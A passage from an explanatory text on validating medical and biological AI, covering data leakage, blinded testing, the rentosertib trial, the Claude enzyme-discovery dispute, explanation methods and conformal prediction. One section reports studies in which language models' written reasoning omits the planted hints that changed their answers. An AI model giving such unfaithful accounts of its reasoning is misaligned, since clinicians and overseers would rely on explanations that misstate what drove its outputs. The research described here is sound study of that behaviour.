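A benchmark overstates how well a model will perform on new biology if many of its test cases are close to the training data. The same kind of leakage occurred in brain scans, where slices from one patient ended up in both the training and test sets. Proteins with a common ancestor often share a shape and a function, and chemists routinely make dozens of compounds that differ by a few atoms. If a random split puts half of these related proteins or compounds in the training set and half in the test set, the model can succeed by matching each test case to the most similar training example.

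Developers use three stricter splits, depending on what the model is for:

| Split | What the developer keeps together | What a good result suggests | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| By protein family | Proteins with similar sequences or structures | The model can handle an unfamiliar protein | The same compounds may appear on both sides |
| By chemical scaffold | Compounds with the same core of rings and links | The model can handle new chemistry | Two cores may differ by a single atom |
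| By time | All results from before a chosen date | The model would have worked if a team had used it then | New results may concern old proteins or compounds |

The best split depends on how the model will be used. A company that plans to improve a known series of compounds doesn't need a model that works on new chemistry, so a split by scaffold would be unfairly hard. If the target is a new protein with no known drugs, the developer should hold out whole protein families, and preferably scaffolds as well. The drop in performance from a random split to a stricter one shows how much the model relied on close similarities between the training and test data.

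Developers can also test a model by removing information it should need. If the model still predicts which compounds bind to a protein when the protein is hidden, it must have learned something about the compounds alone. Perhaps the active compounds in the dataset were larger than the inactive ones.

Some of the studies above took such precautions. Terwilliger and colleagues analysed crystal structures dating from December 2021 to May 2022, after AlphaFold's publication, so the model could not have been trained on them. VARITY was trained on ClinVar, so Bergquist and colleagues used scores from versions of the model that had not been trained on the variant in question. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues accepted possible leakage in one case. To run a model called UCE, they had to include the true reading of the perturbed gene in its input. This could only have helped UCE, but it still performed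 worse than the baselines.

The choice of test cases also affects measured accuracy. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that gives each gene its most common answer from the training data, whatever the perturbation. The rule was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A model can therefore beat chance on a curated benchmark without having learned anything about perturbations.

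### From a ranked list to a clinical trial

Only new experiments can show whether a model finds anything useful, however carefully its developer splits old data into training and test sets. The FDA's draft credibility framework does not cover drug discovery, so drug discovery teams have to set their own standard at each stage.

Suppose a model ranks compounds that might block an enzyme, and a team plans to test the top 20. The team should add 20 compounds chosen by its usual method and label all 40 with codes, so that the person measuring the enzyme doesn't know which are which. Without blinding, a scientist may repeat a disappointing measurement for the model's top-ranked compounds but not for the others. If six of the model's compounds work and two of the others do, the model looks three times as good. But even if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would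 occur about a quarter of the time. The team needs to test more compounds before it can say that the model helps.

A compound that passes this assay may still be a false positive. If 10 of 1,000 tested compounds work, and the assay detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 9 that work and about 50 that don't, so only about 15% of its hits are real. If the team puts these hits through a second assay with the same error rates, about 8 real hits and 2 or 3 false ones will remain, raising the share of real hits to about 77%.

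The second assay helps this much only if its errors differ from those of the first. Some compounds glow, for instance, which can interfere with any assay that measures light. The team should therefore confirm a hit by another method, such as measuring the mass of the reaction products with a mass spectrometer. It should also check that the effect grows with the dose and that the compound works in living cells.

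Another laboratory should then repeat the experiment, preferably with a freshly made batch of the compound, because an impurity in the original batch may have caused the effect. Animal studies then show whether the compound reaches the right organ and whether it does harm at a useful dose, but an animal's disease may differ from the human one. A failure at any of these stages costs much less than a failure in a clinical trial.

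Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through most of these steps. The disease scars the lungs and usually gets worse. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main outcome was safety, and the rate of side effects was broadly similar in all groups.

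The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6 mL) in the 17 on placebo. By a rough calculation, the groups differed by about 119 mL, with an interval from about −11 to 248 mL. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small and short to establish that.

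A larger trial could show that rentosertib works, but not that AI finds better drugs than chemists do. One success has no comparison group and doesn't show how many other AI-designed compounds failed. To judge the method, researchers would have to count every compound that companies developed, with and without AI, and compare the share that succeeded at each stage.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

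Experiments can show whether a finding is true, but not whether it is new or where it came from. Both questions arose about *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which Anthropic published on 23 September 2026. Anthropic had asked its Claude model to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and says its scientists gave only high-level direction.

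About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, spent 21 hours on the search. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, they started with more than 200,000 enzymes, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of short DNA repeats beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. The repeats resembled those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then built the system in their laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs.

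That experiment could have counted against the idea, because a row of repeats that produced no RNA would have looked much less like CRISPR. But it does not show what the system does. Anthropic says the function is still unknown, so the headline's "gene-editing tool" goes well beyond the evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that early experiments suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. A clear test would be to change the sequence of the repeats and see whether the system acts on a different target. The results have appeared only as a preprint.

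Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains. Anthropic presents only the row of repeats and the extra protein as new. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

A University of Copenhagen scientist then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. This raises the possibility that the team's conversations became training data.

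If Claude's training data included the team's conversations, Claude may have recognised the pattern instead of discovering it, as an LLM can recall an exam question. But an agent could also have found the repeats without them, because the repeats were in the databases it searched. A matching result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's training records could help, if they show whether the conversations were included. A stronger test would be to repeat the search several times with a model whose training ended before the team first shared its work. If that model also picked out the system, the conversations were not necessary for finding it.

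The dispute affects who gets credit and what the search shows about Claude's abilities, but not whether the system exists. If anything, the Copenhagen scientist's account makes the biological finding more believable, because he says it matches his own team's work.

Researchers who use AI to find something new should keep a dated record of what they gave the model, what it returned and which version they used. They should also search papers, preprints and databases before claiming to be first. It also helps to ask a few specialists about unpublished work, which these searches will miss.

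## What explanations can show and what they cannot

The agents that searched for new enzymes wrote reports on why their candidates looked interesting, and many medical AI tools also give reasons for their outputs. The value of these reasons depends on where they come from. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow every step from the inputs to the output. Most neural networks are too complex for that, so developers add a post hoc explanation, which the model itself or a separate method produces after the output. A post hoc explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. An explanation can sound convincing without being faithful, and the model can be wrong even when the explanation is faithful.

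### What a readable model revealed about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another method produced rules that a person could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

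Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people with asthma, who are at much higher risk without intensive care.

Most of the tests described so far would have missed this error. The prediction was right for the patients in the records, so it would also have been right for patients held out of training, and at any other hospital that sent people with asthma to intensive care. A silent trial would have missed it too, because the error does harm only once a hospital acts on the predictions, and during the trial doctors would have gone on treating asthma patients as before.

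The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method, over the neural networks, even though on one dataset logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77 and the neural network had 0.86. The team knew how to correct the asthma pattern but was worried about similar patterns it had no way of seeing.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 patients from the project with a generalised additive model, which has this form:

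log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a graph. The one for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over, and this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The team also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and breathing rate, and drew them as coloured grids. Anyone can work out a patient's risk by reading one value off each of the 56 graphs and adding up the values.

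This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but it showed the pattern on a separate graph that an expert could delete or redraw. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, probably because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk on this work, the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the readable rules of the time did not include them.

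Making this model readable reduced its accuracy little, if at all. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (which combine hundreds of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same dataset, which puts them roughly level with the readable model.

Doctors can misread even a readable model. The dataset contains no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because whoever recorded the data entered normal values as 0. The heart rate graph still shows almost no difference in risk across that range, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that heart rate doesn't matter there. An expert who redraws the asthma graph also needs outside knowledge, because the records can't show how many people with asthma would have died without intensive care. Deleting the graph may not remove the pattern,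 since wheezing is another input and could carry part of it.

### Shapley values

The most popular explanations for models that people cannot interpret directly give each input a score for its contribution to the prediction. These scores are usually Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither of two features, 20% with only A, 15% with only B, and 40% with both. The patient has both. To share out the 30 extra points, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

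| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The two averages add up to exactly 30. With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the model's prediction when it has only those features. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which makes about 70 trillion combinations, so software has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model. It also has to decide what "without A" means, because most models cannot run with an input missing. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient has, such as a pregnant man of 80.

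Without A, the model's predicted risk falls by 25 points to 15%, a larger fall than A's score of 17.5 points might suggest. Alone, A adds 10 points and B adds 5. The other 15 come from the combination, and the method splits them equally between A and B, so a list of scores doesn't show how much of each score depends on the other factor.

Shapley values also describe the model, not the disease. For the pneumonia model, they would give asthma a negative score, which would correctly describe the calculation but would be dangerous to read as a fact about asthma. In the original Epic sepsis model, an antibiotic order could receive a positive score because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but withholding the drug would not make the patient safer. If two blood tests carry the same information, a model may use only one, and the other then gets a score near zero even though it is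 just as closely related to the illness.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed scores of this kind to 11 Dutch clinicians. The interviews suggest that clinicians may find such scores hard to believe because they are simple, a quality researchers often praise.

### Testing image heat maps

Explanations for image-reading models are usually heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another, Grad-CAM, combines the signals in one of the network's last layers into a coarse map of regions.

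A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature of that area did. If it colours the lower left lung on an X-ray, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of a rib or the brightness of the whole area. A doctor who sees a cloudy patch there will tend to assume that the model used it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, add that highlighting a relevant area gives a physician little reason to accept an output that she disagrees with.

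To test whether a map depends on what the model has learned, researchers can replace the trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so its map should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on networks for everyday images. Simple pixel-by-pixel maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed because it mostly traces edges in the picture. With this method, a doctor would see a sharp outline of the lungs whatever the network had learned.

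Researchers can also compare the highlighted area with the area radiologists mark. The usual measure divides the overlap by the total area that either covers. If a radiologist marks 400 pixels, the map highlights 600, and 200 are in both, the score is 200/800, or 25%. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists' marks. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located abnormalities less well than a radiologist did. The methods did worst on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

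When an explanation map overlaps poorly with the abnormality on an X-ray, either the map misrepresents the model or the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The overlap score alone can't distinguish between the two. For example, if a model detects a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors have already inserted, an accurate map would highlight the drain. Good overlap isn't conclusive either, because a method that always highlighted the middle of the lungs would score fairly well on many X-rays without reflecting the model.

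Explanations can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback to surgeons* tested SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' skill from videos of operations. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the system's explanations of how well surgeons handled the needle scored 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones. Developers who test a model's accuracy in subgroups should therefore also test the reliability of its explanations in those subgroups.

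### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Even a faithful explanation is useless to a clinician if it doesn't improve their decisions. Studies that test whether explanations improve decisions have to include wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so believing it could not lead participants into error.

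Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a much more demanding experiment, which they published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. The patients were written cases with chest X-rays. Every clinician saw three cases with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A random half also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

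| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have given some protection, but not nearly enough to cancel the harm. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

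*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying outputs instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy as evidence against explanations. This is misleading because accuracy fell at least as much without them. The experiment shows that explanations failed to prevent the harm, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

Later experiments have had broadly similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct AI advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations increased appropriate reliance on the study's combined measure, as predicted, but the whole improvement came from cases where the AI was right.

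An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy without making them any better at telling right advice from wrong, so accuracy gains reported in the literature can mislead readers. Suppose an explanation makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, they will accept four more right answers and one more wrong one, and average accuracy will rise by about three points. If the AI is right in only 20 cases, the same explanation will lower accuracy by about three points. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a clinician study in which explanations improved performance on a measure that combined accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. That result is encouraging, but readers can't tell from the combined figure whether clinicians rejected more of the wrong advice.

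Language models make the problem harder to study, because asking for an explanation can change the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases:

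| GPT-4's output | Share of cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But the diagnoses GPT-4 gave with this reasoning were also more accurate than those it gave alone, by 5 percentage points, or one case in 20. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, so much of the benefit may have come from following a more accurate model. A cleaner design would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

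Citations can serve as explanations too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them the answer and sources from CORA, an LLM that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the sources:

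| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: corrected the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Relying on the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned a correct answer for it in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and support was not assigned at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from the hardest questions.

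Better-written explanations may lead people to accept more of an AI's wrong advice. A study in *Radiology*, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, found that higher-quality rationales from an LLM made readers of chest images less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its incorrect ones. Expertise gave some protection. In a dermatology experiment described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. However, a 2023 study cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that less experienced clinicians may also benefit most from good explanations.

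The same paper describes a more hopeful result from 2024, in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the X-ray than with explanations that compared it to a typical case. One possible reason is that a radiologist can look at the marked feature and disagree. Explanations that help people check an output ought to be more useful than those that only make it more convincing.

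Reviews of the research do not identify one type of explanation as best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Results were more promising for explanations that show similar past cases or name a recognisable medical feature, though the reviewers consider the evidence fragile. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that whether the AI was right and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than whether the AI gave an explanation.

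Clinicians' opinions of AI explanations are a poor guide to whether those explanations help. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Of these, 88% thought it important that AI explain its diagnoses, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows how a patient's risk changes over time and which measurements drive it. The 16 clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Explanations don't reliably increase trust either. Of the ten studies covered by Rosenbacke (2024) in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, five found that explanations increased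 trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could increase or decrease it.

### When a language model explains itself

The reasoning an LLM writes out may leave out something that influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by adding information to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, a tester could ask about a breathless patient twice, the second time adding that the referring doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. If the model switches its diagnosis to a clot and cites the patient's fast heart rate but not the doctor's suspicion, its explanation has left out what changed its answer.

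In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two LLMs worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions, and their accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

Newer models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, do better but still leave a lot out of their stated reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Neither is a current model, and the questions were not about patients, so the rates may differ for the tools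 doctors use now. The test also can't measure how often an influence the testers didn't plant, such as the patient's ethnicity, affects an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

A doctor can still use unfaithful reasoning if she treats it as an argument, as she would a colleague's, and checks the facts and each step. If she confirms that the patient's heart rate is 130 and that the guideline recommends a scan, she has grounds for ordering one, however the model arrived at the idea. But she can't conclude that nothing else influenced the answer. If she suspects that a particular detail did, she can remove it and ask again several times, since a single changed answer may be due to chance.

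### Features inside biological models

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it for an explanation. A protein language model represents each amino acid in a protein as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle them:

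1. It converts the list x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero for any one amino acid.
2. It tries to rebuild the original list from those few active features, which gives an approximation x̂.
3. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty for active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the amino acids that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. If 95 of the top 100 lie where a protein binds zinc, the feature probably represents zinc binding.

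Simon and Zou (2025) applied this method to the protein model ESM-2 in *InterPLM* and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. Some apparent mistakes were informative. For example, one feature responded to a protein that the researchers' main database did not list as having the matching motif, but another database did.

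These matches show that the model contains information biologists already had, but not that it uses the information for a given prediction. To test that, researchers can switch a feature off or turn it up and see whether the output changes as expected. Simon and Zou did this for a feature linked to repeating glycines, a kind of amino acid, and the model then predicted more glycine at the expected spacing. This kind of test only shows how the model behaves. To confirm something new about biology, a laboratory would have to change the amino acids that a feature marks and measure whether the protein loses the predicted function, with changes elsewhere in the protein for comparison. Simon and Zou checked their features against databases and by computer, not with laboratory experiments.

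A feature with no known match is a hypothesis. It might be an undiscovered motif, a quirk of the training data, or an artifact of the autoencoder, which only approximates the model and may find different features if retrained from another random start.

### Must a medical AI be understandable?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks patients have more to gain from accuracy than from understanding. As Hatherley and colleagues report, he compares opaque models to drugs such as lithium, which doctors prescribe without being sure why they work. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since some patients will be worse off if a hospital picks a less accurate model so that its doctors can follow it.

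The comparison with drugs is a good argument for relying on trials, but a much weaker one for relying on accuracy. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug. The pneumonia model's AUROC measured how well it predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if hospitals followed it. London's argument therefore applies well to the AI-supported screening in MASAI, a randomised trial, but poorly to the many systems tested only for accuracy. A trial of the pneumonia model might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after patients had come to harm. Researchers found it without harming patients by reading the model.

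Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy benefits patients only if clinicians use the output well. People often reject advice from algorithms they find opaque, so a slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand could do more good. This is possible, but it needs its own evidence, and the experiments on explanations give it little support. At Penda, clinical officers did not act on much of AI Consult's sound advice, even though it was written in plain language.

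Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that readable models can perform as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so people usually don't have to choose between readability and accuracy. She thinks they should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless no readable model can match it. The pneumonia results support her, as do Caruana and colleagues' results for predicting readmission to hospital, where their readable model had an AUROC of 0.783 and the best unreadable one 0.784. Her case is less settled for images, although she and Joanna Radin cite several image models that developers made more readable without losing much accuracy. Her rule is hardest to apply to LLMs, since nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation with a patient.

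*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises Ghassemi and colleagues as arguing that common post hoc explanation methods may fail to justify individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. An explanation can simplify and still be useful if its users know when it fails. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that never attract each other, but engineers can still use it to predict pressure because they know at what temperatures and pressures it becomes inaccurate. Few post hoc methods come with comparable limits, and until they do, Ghassemi and colleagues are right to doubt that these methods can justify a single decision.

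A woman deciding whether to have both breasts removed needs to know why her doctor recommends it over a smaller operation, and she can't learn that from hearing that the software is usually right. Her doctor can take the reasons from trials of the two operations and from the patient's test results. If neither supports the recommendation, a heat map from the software doesn't justify it.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

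Explanations are most useful for debugging, because developers can compare many of them and follow up with experiments. One heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray proves little. If 200 maps highlight it, the model may be relying on the marker that a hospital places there, and the developer can cover the marker and see whether the predictions change. *Mask of Truth* (2025) notes that methods for detecting such shortcuts often look for a single type that researchers already know about. Browsing explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. A readable model is better still, because the developer can inspect all of it.

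Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts the system used and what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Suppose a patient's risk score would have fallen below the treatment threshold if her record had not listed heart failure. If she has never had heart failure, her doctor can correct the record and run the model again. The explanation has to come from the actual model, because one based on an approximation may be wrong about how the correction will change the result. The explanation also doesn't show that treating a real case of heart failure would lower the risk by the same amount.

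An explanation used to form a hypothesis only has to be worth testing. For example, a high Shapley value for an unexpected blood protein is a reason to measure that protein in new patients, even though the value may come from a batch of samples that one laboratory handled differently.

Clinicians most want an explanation to provide evidence that a particular output is correct, which is what current methods do worst. If a radiologist sees a fracture where the software has drawn a box, she has confirmed the output by examining the image herself, and the box only showed her where to look. If she can't see one, a second X-ray from another angle might provide evidence of a fracture, but a clearer box or a more fluent written explanation would not.

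## Judging whether a single output is reliable

The most dependable checks on a single output compare it with something outside the model. For example, a second X-ray can confirm a fracture flagged by software, because the new image doesn't depend on that software. When no outside check can settle the matter in time, users have to rely on the model's own signals of uncertainty, which can also be wrong.

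### What a user can check without special tools

A user can start by asking whether the patient fits the model's intended use. If a developer tested a sepsis score only on adults in general wards, nobody knows how well it works for someone who has just had a kidney transplant. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends that reports list the model's version, intended use and contraindications, so that users don't have to search for them.

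Wrong or missing inputs can also make an output unreliable. If someone enters a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, a program that doses by weight will more than double the dose, and nothing in the output will look odd. Missing inputs are harder to notice because software may fill the gap with a typical value and still show a score. Epic's advice to disregard first-hour sepsis scores from patients without a blood count guards against this.

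Finally, the user can trace the claim to a source or confirm it with an independent test. If an LLM suggests a dose, the user can find the dose in the drug's official label and check that it applies to this patient. Some lung cancer software predicts whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends sequencing the tumour's DNA when the prediction is unclear. It also recommends that a person score PD-L1, a protein that also guides treatment, when the result is near 1% or 50%, where a small error could change the treatment. Asking a second LLM is a much weaker test, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

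No source or immediate test can confirm a predicted 20% risk of sepsis, so users need to know how uncertain the model is. However, Navarro-Ballester (2026) notes in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* that AI systems in clinical use often give only a simple confidence score.

### Probabilities, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest signal is the model's own probability. If an image reader is well calibrated, a diagnosis it gives with 55% probability needs checking far more than one it gives with 97%. But that calibration is based on earlier patients and may not hold for the current one. Many image readers also have to divide 100% among a fixed list of diagnoses, so they can give a high probability to a wrong diagnosis when the right one isn't on the list.

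Another signal is disagreement among several models. A developer can train five models on different samples of the data and treat a case as uncertain when their answers differ widely. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* tested a combination of models on skin images. Accuracy was 89.7% on all images and 93.2% after setting aside the 10% with the most uncertain results. Per 1,000 images, that is about 103 errors, with 42 among the 100 uncertain images and 61 among the 900 that the system would have answered.

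Agreement between models is misleading when they share a weakness. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared differently designed models that outline liver tumours on scans. The models failed on the same cases from outside the training data, and tumour size mattered more than model design. Agreement between them on such a case would have falsely reassured a user.

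A third signal indicates that an input is unlike the training data. Software can measure how far a new image lies from the training images, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* tested the second method by training a model on four of five subtypes of breast cancer and then giving it cases of the fifth. The average uncertainty doubled, from 0.133 to 0.271. This is encouraging, but an average does not show how many cases a detector would catch. The method would also miss unfamiliar cases that the model classifies confidently but wrongly.

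Detectors can also flag harmless differences, such as a new brand of scanner. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, two detectors flagged a change in the data for every task. The model's measure of uncertainty still worked well on some tasks and failed badly on others, but the detectors could not distinguish between the two groups.

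### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses, much like the list of possibilities a doctor draws up before ordering tests. The developer chooses how often the set may leave out the true diagnosis. With an error target of 10%, it works like this:

1. The developer takes 999 patients with known diagnoses whom it did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
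2. For each patient, it calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it calculates the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less.

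A breathless patient might then get this result:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Error score if true | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 52% | 0.48 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 12% | 0.88 | No |
| Asthma | 5% | 0.95 | No |

The 900th score is the right cut-off because the new patient makes 1,000 in total. If she resembles the calibration cases, her true error score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 1,000th. It falls in the first 900 places, and so within the cut-off, 90% of the time. In general, with n calibration cases and an error target α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and

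P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The method assumes nothing about how the model works. Its guarantee is the same for a bad model as for a good one, although a bad model produces larger sets. The method does assume that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning they resemble each other as if all were drawn at random from the same pool.

### How the guarantee can mislead

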